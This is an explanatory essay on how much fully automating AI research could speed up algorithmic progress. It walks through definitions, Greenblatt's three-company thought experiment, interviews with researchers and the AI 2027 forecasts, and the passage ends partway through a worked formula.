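# Could automating AI research speed it up more than twentyfold, and how long would the speedup last?

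## What does an AI R&D multiplier measure?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. People used to do nearly all of this work. AI systems now write much of the code and do a growing share of the rest, and the leading companies intend to have them do all of it. AI R&D is fully automated when AI systems can do every research and engineering task in AI development as well as the best humans.

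The AI R&D multiplier is the pace at which AI methods improve with AI help, divided by the pace human researchers would manage alone. A multiplier of 1 means the AI systems add nothing, while at 20, the progress human researchers would make alone in a year takes about 18 days.

### Where AI progress comes from

Developers train a language model by running a program that feeds it a vast amount of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces the improvement between models to two sources. The first is more computing power, or compute, which comes from bigger budgets and better chips. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly rambled.

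The second source is better methods, which here include the model's architecture, the training procedure, the choice of data, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the tools around the finished model. Some researchers call this software progress. The more common name is algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because it also covers better data. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may account for most of this progress.

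Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level, so a method that needs half the compute doubles efficiency. The paper's simplest benchmark is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss (a score for how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5x a year.

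The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a sense of where such gains come from. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on the same eight chips, as fast as they can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, as the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One record came from little more than switching to a newly released software library, which made training 30% faster. Another introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers, which developers of far larger models later adopted. Because the gains multiply, many modest ones together produced a 31-fold speedup.

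The 700-fold figure counts everything that shortens training on fixed hardware, including tricks that keep the chips busier or let them work at lower numerical precision. Counting only the arithmetic operations that training requires, METR estimates a gain of about 1.6–1.7x a year, which compounds to something like 30-fold over the seven years. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, gets almost the same yearly rate for operations, and about 2.2x once he adds a rough allowance for better data and better use of it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calculated that the cost of training a GPT-2-level model fell 600-fold, from about $43,000 to $73, but that includes cheaper hardware, so only part of it is algorithmic progress.

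Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it combines both sources of progress in one measure. If a company uses ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises 30-fold. By this measure, it should get about the same model as if it had kept the old methods and used 30 times the compute.

### What twenty times faster means

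The multiplier applies to the pace of progress, and progress is exponential. At the GPT-2 rate of 2.5x a year, a multiplier of 20 means a 2.5-fold gain every 18 days, rather than 50x a year. Over a year, those twenty gains compound to roughly 90 million-fold. AI methods may not have that much room left to improve, which is one reason to doubt that a 20x pace would last a full year.

Thinking in years of human research is easier. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that estimates of what happens after automation often start by comparing the speed of algorithmic research with its speed in earlier years, when humans did it, and converting the result into years of progress.

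An AI R&D multiplier compares the pace of research with the pace humans would manage without AI. If AI tools had already doubled the pace at some company, a multiplier of 20 would be only ten times faster than its current pace. Published estimates use slightly different baselines. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) compares progress after full automation with the pace of 2020–2024.

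### Three speedups that people confuse

Uplift is how much more productive AI makes one researcher or one task. For example, an AI tool that lets a researcher write code ten times faster gives a tenfold uplift in coding. Uplift is the easiest kind of speedup to notice, but it is the least reliable guide to the pace of progress.

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's week and a tool makes it ten times faster. The other half, spent choosing ideas and interpreting results, goes no faster. A week's work now takes 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is 1.8 times as productive. If the company gives everyone the tool, its algorithmic progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers have to test the extra ideas on the same chips. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour when the chips for experiments stay fixed. Making every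 researcher 1.8 times as productive therefore speeds up algorithmic progress by a multiplier of about 1.35.

Reported uplift figures raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code its engineers merge, and technical staff surveyed have reported gains of about 2x to 4x in their own productivity. In a note on the cost-effectiveness of AI agents, METR (2026) is very cautious about the survey figures and finds code output hard to translate into research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues expect research output to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only one input to research.

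The third speedup is the overall progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve from all causes, including growth in compute. It is smaller than the AI R&D multiplier whenever the AI R&D multiplier is above 1, because better researchers don't directly make chip factories run faster.

### From algorithmic progress to overall progress

Effective compute is a product, so the growth rates of its two factors add. Let s be the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and M the AI R&D multiplier. Automation speeds up the algorithmic share M times. If compute goes on growing as before, the remaining share, 1 − s, carries on at its old pace. Therefore

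overall progress multiplier = s × M + (1 − s).

With s = 0.5 and M = 20, the overall multiplier is 10 + 0.5 = 10.5. The coding tool from the example, with a multiplier of 1.35, would speed up overall progress by about 17%.

Almost all of the 10.5 comes from the first term. Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed after automation, so they drop the second term. They also set s to one half, so three years of overall progress in one year means six years of algorithmic progress in one year. At a multiplier of 20, their convention gives 10 instead of 10.5, a negligible difference.

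The value of s matters much more. We can calculate s by dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by the logarithm of the yearly gain in effective compute. Both rates are hard to observe from outside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010, but they warn that data on models since 2024 are scarce.

Estimates of progress in algorithmic efficiency vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes three similar ones: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute required halves every eight months, another estimate of about 3x a year, and a guess of about 4x a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is much higher, at 10x a year, because it covers all of training, including the reasoning training that older estimates mostly leave out. His 80% interval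 runs from 2x to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, 16x–60x per year for 2023–2025, by following the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. This measures how quickly followers can repeat a leader's work with little compute, not how quickly the leader advances. Catching up often relies on distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Ho describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves followers compute, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the larger one.

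The table converts some of these rates into s, with training compute growing 4.5x a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share s | Overall multiplier at M = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (initial training, small models) | 0.21 | 5.0 |
| 2.5x (the GPT-2 yardstick) | 0.38 | 8.2 |
| 3x (initial training, older models) | 0.42 | 9.0 |
| 10x (all training, Ho's best guess) | 0.60 | 12.5 |
| 60x (catch-up, top of the range) | 0.73 | 14.9 |

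Because s depends on logarithms, it varies less than the rates used to calculate it. The rates in the first column span a factor of forty, while the values of s in the last column span a factor of three. The rates that best describe modern language models, between 3x and 10x, give an s between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 0.5 is a reasonable working value. Ho observes that in the year before he wrote, capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute, so s may have been higher lately.

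### Is the split between algorithms and compute real?

A deeper problem with s is that the formula treats algorithms and compute as separate contributions, but the evidence suggests that they interact.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much compute each one saved. Together, those innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and others from the published literature explained less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from changes that save more compute the bigger the model gets. The main example is the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. According to Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer's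 advantage was 6.3x in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26x in one thirty times larger. The total gain passes 20,000x when extrapolated to a run of 10^23 operations, which is far beyond the 10^18 at which the experiments stopped.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such methods scale-dependent. Scale-independent methods save the same proportion of compute at any size. If scale-dependent methods dominate, part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from buying more chips. Researchers invented the transformer once, for example, but its measured gain kept growing as training runs got larger. A company that automated its research without increasing its compute would lose that part of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them,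 and past that point faster research adds nothing. They also caution against relying too heavily on this case, because growing compute may have led researchers to methods that suit large scales, and they might look for other kinds if it stopped growing.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of the compute that companies use for experiments. If that is right, growth in compute has been raising both terms of the formula, and human researchers have contributed less to the first term than s implies. The conversion is still worth using, since nobody has a better one that is as simple. But 10.5 is probably too high if compute stops growing, and the evidence isn't enough to tell by how much.

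### What goes into the multiplier

Arguments about how large M could be depend mainly on four quantities. One is research effort, the total useful research labour, human or AI, taking into account the number of researchers, their speed and their quality. Another is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. It excludes the computing power that runs the AI researchers themselves or trains the final model.

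Serial speed is how fast one researcher thinks and works, as distinct from how many work in parallel. The distinction matters because extra researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for results that others have yet to produce. Economists model this with the parallelisation exponent, λ, the power to which research effort is raised to give the pace of progress. Doubling the number of researchers would double the pace if λ were 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, the value in Davidson and Houlden's median case. These figures ignore any shortage of chips for experiments.

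AI researchers could be both more numerous and faster, but an increase in speed would help more than an equal increase in numbers. With experiment compute fixed, Davidson and Houlden calculate that having 30 times as many researchers would speed up algorithmic progress 2.8 times, while making each existing researcher 30 times faster would speed it up 5.5 times. Faster researchers avoid the diminishing returns from adding more people working in parallel, though they still have to share the same compute.

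All of this concerns the multiplier on the day AI systems take over the research. How it changes afterwards is a separate question with its own evidence. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, which slows progress, but it also makes the AI researchers better or cheaper to run, which speeds progress up. These later changes can matter more than the initial multiplier. A multiplier that began at 20 and halved every three months would deliver just under seven years of algorithmic progress in its first year, while one that stayed at 8 would deliver eight years.

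## Why might full automation speed up AI research twentyfold?

No company has yet handed all of its AI research to AI systems, so nobody can measure how much this would speed up the research. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and Eli Lifland proposed a way to reason about it in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They first ask how badly an AI company would do with much less labour than it has now, which is easier to picture than a company with thousands of times more. They then argue that the gain from adding labour should be about as large as the loss from taking it away.

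### Three imaginary companies

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future, and it has a year to work. It has 4,000 researchers and engineers. About 300 of them have years of experience in AI, and most of the rest are typical tech employees hired in a hurry. The company owns 10 million H100s, Nvidia chips that people in the field use as a unit of computing power.

SlowCorp has one week and 800 staff, none better than the median researcher at a leading company. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and 200,000 staff, all as good as the hundred best researchers in the world. Greenblatt adjusts the number of chips so that all three companies use the same total amount of computing.

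| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading company | Mixed, with some of the best | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers think and work 50 times faster than people, and SlowCorp's week stands for a year in which everyone works 50 times slower. If the table were taken literally, AutomatedCorp could train one model for five years on 50,000 chips. A real automated company would have to finish that training run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, so Greenblatt tells readers to ignore any advantage of this kind. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*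 still kept thinking about how slowly chips exchange data, which would cripple a one-week company however good its staff were.

### From a tenfold slowdown to a twentyfold speedup

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If that is right, cutting labour this far makes algorithmic progress at least ten times slower.

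The gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. Speed again differs by a factor of 50, but staff numbers differ by a factor of 50 rather than five, and AutomatedCorp's staff are also better. Greenblatt therefore expects a speedup of at least about 10x, with a best guess of around 20x, though the post gives no calculation for the extra factor of two. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would roughly keep up with NormalCorp should expect little speedup from automation.

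Other researchers share the starting intuition. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They don't quantify the slowdown, and they thank Greenblatt for feedback, so their judgement is not fully independent.

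The staff numbers are lopsided on purpose, to allow for crowding. When researchers duplicate each other's work, the second copy of a discovery is worth very little, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out. Greenblatt assumes that crowding gets much worse as a company grows. In terms of the parallelisation exponent λ, the numbers correspond to 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one:

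(4,000 / 800)^0.7 ≈ 3.1

(200,000 / 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3.2

On these assumptions, growing from 4,000 to 200,000 people helps about as much as growing from 800 to 4,000. But a commenter worried that a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred 10x to 20x. Greenblatt replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest value Greenblatt knew of in the literature, 50 times the staff would be worth a fivefold increase in speed. The larger gain comes from each researcher being 50 times faster.

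We can check these guesses against Davidson and Houlden's square-root rule. AutomatedCorp's speed and numbers together multiply research effort by 50 × 3.2, or about 160, which gives a speedup of about 13x. A 20x speedup takes 400 times the effort, so the researchers' higher quality would have to contribute another factor of 2.5. That seems plausible for a company that replaces mostly ordinary staff with the best in the world. If the extra copies added nothing, the 50x speed alone would give a speedup of about 7x. These figures assume that the square-root rule still holds after such a large increase in labour. People who expect a shortage of computing power for experiments deny that it would.

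### Is the step up worth as much as the step down?

People need days to settle into a research project, so they may get much more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week. That would make SlowCorp, which has only a week, look worse than it should. Greenblatt suggests giving it two weeks with the same total computing. By the square-root rule, that changes SlowCorp's slowdown from about 12x to about 9x, which weakens the argument only slightly. For the same reasons, a 50-year project might achieve more than 50 separate one-year projects, but Greenblatt concedes that cutting a year to a week probably hurts more than extending it to 50 years helps.

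A related objection from the comments is harder to answer. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody today would know how to use them, because AI companies have built their methods around the current ratio of people to chips. If SlowCorp had always had few, slow researchers, it would have automated its routine tests long ago and designed training runs that finish within a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than a company that suddenly lost its staff. So part of SlowCorp's slowdown comes from the suddenness of the change, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't get a matching speedup from that part. The commenter found it impossible to guess how fast the better-adapted SlowCorp would be.

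The companies also differ asymmetrically in the quality of their staff. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people at a level NormalCorp already has. If a handful of exceptional researchers produce most of the important ideas, losing them would badly hurt SlowCorp, but having 200,000 of them would help AutomatedCorp much less than their number might suggest. Greenblatt restores the symmetry by shifting everyone's ability by the same amount, so that SlowCorp's best researcher is as good as today's median and AutomatedCorp's best is far better than any human. But this adjusted AutomatedCorp differs from what Greenblatt expects of early automation, which is large numbers of AI systems at the level of the best humans rather than a few superhuman ones. The asymmetry remains for a company with that kind of staff, and it counts against a 20x speedup.

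Companies may also have hired until another dollar spent on staff brings in as much as another dollar spent on chips. From that balance, a large cut in either could slow research more than an equally large increase would speed it up. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its crop, but a farm with a hundred times as much water gains little. The reply is that the ratio of chips to staff has already changed enormously. Computing power for research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the current boom, and extra chips remained useful. Greenblatt adds that companies can't buy much faster or much better people at any price, so today's labour supply doesn't reflect a careful balance. However, the growth since AlexNet came from adding chips, so it is weaker evidence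 about what happens when labour grows and chips don't.

### The slow aliens

There must be some limit to how much extra thought can help, since a company that had done all the useful theory and picked the best possible experiments would gain nothing from more, but nobody knows how far away that limit is. Today's researchers may already get nearly everything they can out of their chips, in which case faster thinking would add little. Greenblatt doubts that anyone could know this without running experiments that vary the amount of labour.

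Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than we do, whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have about as much computing power as we do. They could write the same essay about three companies. Their step to an automated company would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. An alien sceptic might say that their researchers were already close to saturation, but we would know that was wrong. Greenblatt concludes that we should guess about the same speedup for our own step to an automated company as for the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, since we can't tell whether we are in the same position as the aliens.

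The alien example also avoids the objection about adaptation, because the aliens' research methods would have developed around slow thinkers. But most people have no clear intuition about how fast an alien AI industry would move, so this version loses much of what made SlowCorp persuasive.

The alien argument also has a gap. It shows that we have no special reason to expect the returns to labour to collapse exactly where we are now, but they could still decline gradually all the way along. Each step up would then be worth a little less than the step down from the same place, for the aliens as well as for us. To justify "at least 10x", something extra on the upward side would have to make up the difference. The larger staff can't, because the allowance for crowding already offsets their extra numbers. Only the quality of the researchers is left, and the symmetry is weakest there.

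Greenblatt accepts that some kinds of evidence could break the symmetry. One is a detailed account of how research turns labour and chips into progress, good enough to show that returns fall off near today's level, though Greenblatt doesn't know how anyone would produce a reliable one. Experiments are more promising. A company could, for instance, give several teams the same chips but different amounts of skilled labour, then compare their results. Analogies with other industries would not settle the question, because the aliens could cite the same analogies.

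### Where the 200,000 researchers come from

AutomatedCorp's researchers do as much work as ten million people. The numbers are essentially those of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that describes month by month how a company might automate its own research, and Greenblatt independently gets similar ones. They apply once a company has what AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.

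Greenblatt supposes that the company uses a fifth of its 10 million chips to run AI researchers. If each researcher needs about ten chips to run at 50 times human speed, those two million chips can run about 200,000 of them. At human speed, one researcher would need about a fifth of a chip. Greenblatt notes that this is close to estimates of the computation in human thought, which equate one second of thought with 0.1 to 1 second of work by an H100.

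The one-fifth share is a guess that Greenblatt also gave in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. Experiments would get three-fifths of the computing power, large training runs the last fifth, and customers almost nothing. He thought OpenAI was then using about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers.

Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce from hardware that already exists. They write that one developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Their supplementary material works this out from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day, and they take a researcher's working day to be worth about 500,000 tokens:

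10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in the tokens per day of work, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 500,000 tokens is less certain. It is the average that models wrote in benchmark runs of up to eight hours, and models might need to write more or less than that to match a day's work by a top researcher.

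Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), whose method Chan and colleagues follow, provides figures for checking their estimate. It estimates from OpenAI's chips and message traffic that the company generates about 19 trillion tokens a day. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million. Using that range in Chan and colleagues' division gives 1.25 million to 12.5 million researchers, which supports "at least millions", though only barely at the low end. Epoch AI's own estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

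Both estimates count all the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that now serve customers. They also assume that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as current systems. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. A much more pessimistic method mentioned by Epoch AI, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, still gives around 100,000 workers, or 25 times NormalCorp's staff.

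These are estimates of what the chips could support if AI systems could do the whole job. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times faster. Agent-3 is excellent at coding but poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. AI agents at OpenAI are also far from forming a workforce like AutomatedCorp's. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. The equivalent figure for AutomatedCorp, measured against NormalCorp's staff, would be 2,500.

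### How fast would they work?

Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its 50x speed. That figure includes how quickly a model writes and a factor of three from working day and night. Greenblatt also counts the time AI researchers would save by coordinating better and by handing easy work to weaker, faster models.

Running each copy of a model faster reduces the total amount of text the chips can generate. A chip normally generates text for many copies at once, so each time it reads the model's numbers from memory, it can use them for all of those copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works through an example with 1,000 powerful chips of a type it expects in 2027. Those chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading each running model over ten chips and serving only ten copies with it would let every copy reach 1,350 tokens a second, but the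 chips could then run only 1,000 copies. Each copy would be 30 times faster, while the chips' total output would fall about 15-fold. Greenblatt's figure of a fifth of a chip per human-speed researcher doesn't account for this effect.

In the forecast, companies choose something in between. When the superhuman AI researcher arrives, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run 500,000 copies at 360 tokens a second each. How much faster that is than a person depends on how many tokens the work takes. Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed comes to roughly 8 tokens a second, which would make the AI researchers 43 times faster. But if they need as many tokens as GPT-5 did on the hour-long software tasks, they would be only 1.3 to 13 times faster, or 4 to 39 times if we count the nights and weekends they also work. A 50x speed therefore requires models that use fewer tokens for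 the same work, or large savings from coordination and dividing up tasks.

A slower workforce would lower the multiplier even if it did the same total work. A million researchers at 10 times human speed do as much work as 200,000 at 50 times. But with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.3, the slower workforce multiplies research effort by about 52 instead of 160. The square-root rule then gives a multiplier of 7 instead of 13, again before counting quality.

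The first AI systems able to do the job may also be far too expensive for this. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that automating one research engineer might at first take $10–20 million of computing a year, and that such a system could be slow because it would have to think for a long time. AutomatedCorp runs a human-speed researcher on a fifth of an H100, and *AI 2027* puts the cost of owning a whole one at about $40,000. Costs would have to fall more than a thousandfold to get from $10 million a year to that level. Chan and colleagues cite past price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for running a model at a fixed level of ability. At those rates, a company that started at $10 million would reach AutomatedCorp's costs in one to three years. Automated research could shorten the wait, and Greenblatt expects costs to drop quickly. Greenblatt also says that the scenario may describe a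 company some time after it first automates its research, so the 20x guess need not apply from the start.

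## What multipliers do researchers and forecasters expect?

Greenblatt's guess of around 20x is one of the few published estimates for full automation. The others come from interviews with AI researchers, a forecast based partly on small surveys, and a mathematical model whose settings are mostly guesses. As published, they range from 1.5x to more than 400x, but converting them to the same units removes much of that spread.

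### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company that had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies. The copies had the same skills as the originals but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had enough extra chips to run the copies.

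The researchers first picked one of their own projects that had taken at least a month and estimated how long the copies would need for it. Then they estimated how quickly the company would make the AI progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years. Forethought summarises the answers as a speedup of 2x to 20x, though one researcher gave an estimate as low as 1.5x for the first few years.

| Researcher | Speedup over the shortest period estimated | Speedup for ten years of normal progress | AI R&D multiplier implied by the shortest period |
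|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 2–2.5x | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3x | – | 5.7 |
| 3 | 20x | – | 39 |
| 4 | 10x | 2.5–3.3x | 19 |
| 5 | 3x | 5–10x | 5 |

The interviewers asked about AI progress as a whole, so the last column converts the researchers' answers into AI R&D multipliers. If algorithms account for half of past progress, an overall speedup of 10x requires an AI R&D multiplier of 19. On that basis, one researcher expected far more than 20x, one expected almost exactly 20x, and the other three expected 2x to 6x.

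The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10x to about 3x over a longer stretch of progress, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. One interviewee argued that once the company had used up the easy gains, better algorithms would need more computing power. Another expected a breakthrough as big as the transformer within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

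Most of the interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't help enormously. The case for a large speedup is that better researchers would learn more from each experiment. They could catch bugs beforehand, watch every run and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. One interviewee counted an experiment that answers a misguided question as a kind of bug, and thought avoiding such experiments would save a lot.

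Interviewees disagreed widely about how much small experiments would help. These experiments mostly take coding time, so a company with unlimited coders could run many more of them. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make experimental work 10 times faster, while Researcher 1 estimated a gain of 5%. One limitation is that some methods only work on large models. For example, one interviewee said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works on GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-2.

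The researchers' estimates of individual gains don't fit their direct answers about the overall speedup very well. Researcher 3 gave ranges for the gains from fewer bugs, better experiment design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. Even the low ends of those ranges multiply to 400x, while Researcher 3's direct answer was 20x. Researcher 5's highest figures for the same four gains multiply to only 1.5x, while the direct answer was at least 3x. The figures needn't match exactly, because the gains overlap and the list leaves out others, such as faster coding. But gaps this large suggest that the researchers made quick guesses rather than careful calculations.

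### How AI 2027 arrived at 25x

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used these interviews a year later in the takeoff forecast for AI 2027. They assigned a multiplier to each of four milestones.

| Milestone | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coders | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researchers at everything | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human AI researchers | 250 |
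| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

At each of the first three, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for the superhuman coder by listing the ways nearly instant coding would help. The largest gain came from flexibility in assigning chips. Companies now spread their chips over several projects, partly because a single project would leave chips idle while people wrote code. With instant coding, a company could give all its chips to its most important project for a while. They guessed this was worth 1.5x to 3x. With smaller gains from experiments that were less compute-intensive, cleaner or more elaborate, the total came to 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x.

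The same approach gave 417x for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters rejected that figure because it felt too high, and they acknowledged that the approach's failure here also counts against the 5x estimate. Two other methods gave 26x and 24x, so they settled on 25x.

The 26x starts with researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips, and who therefore have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own working time. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that a tenth of their computing power would cut their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at leading companies needs more computing power. Extrapolating to a thirtieth, they got 22%, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8x, but the slip makes little difference.) The remaining factors were 3x for having 30 times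 as many researchers, 2.5x for raising everyone to the level of the best, and a reduction of roughly half because copies of one model share the same blind spots:

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 because AI systems don't need to sleep, which would bring the total to about 37x. The factors for speed and numbers are close to the 5.5x and 2.8x that Davidson and Houlden calculate for the same changes.

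The 2.5x for quality comes from a survey of eight people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one in which everyone was as good as the best employee and one in which everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was that the first would do research 6.25 times faster, compared with the 4x that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed. Since real companies already employ some of their best people, they used the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

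The 24x figure comes from the Forethought interviews. The geometric mean of the five answers for the shortest period is 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that mean to remove the contribution of growing computing power, then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 to account for quality.

They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both calculations rely on the survey of eight friends. The interview-based calculation also leaves out the penalty for shared blind spots. Including that penalty reduces 24x to about 12x.

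The higher multipliers depend on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The median answer in the survey was that taste alone accounts for a 3.25x difference between a company of the best researchers and a company of median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent AI researcher as two such gaps above the best human. Two gaps multiply progress by about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25x to 250x. They then guessed another factor of eight for superintelligence.

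This extrapolates a guess about the staff of a few companies far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that ability shows no sign of levelling off among the best researchers, so there is probably a lot of room above them. That is a reasonable argument for some room, but it doesn't establish how much. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a speedup of 2,500x could require. AI researchers would have to do four things, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement: choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and run them on a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

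### Separating coding from taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, replaced the hand-set multipliers with a formula. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding labour, experiment compute and research taste separately. More coding labour lets a company run experiments faster until it runs short of computing power. Better research taste makes each experiment more useful, so it keeps helping after that point.

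A reader set out the equations in the comments on the forum version of the post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). At any given level of software, the pace of progress is proportional to T × X, where T is the company's average research taste and X is its experiment throughput, or how much experimenting it gets done. If experiment compute stays fixed and we measure everything relative to today,

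X = [α + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labour, reduced to allow for crowding, and α sets how much computing power matters relative to labour. The median value of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, X has a ceiling of α^(1/ρ), however many coders the company adds. The forecasters are extremely unsure where the ceiling is, and their 90% interval for it runs from 2x to 201x.

We can use the formula to get rough multipliers for the AI 2027 milestones. Thirty times as many coders, each 30 times faster, make L equal to 30 × √30, or about 164, since the model takes the square root of numbers to allow for crowding. A ceiling of 20x, the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, makes α about 0.63. Then

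X = [0.63 + 0.37 × 164^(−0.155)]^(−6.45) ≈ 4.3

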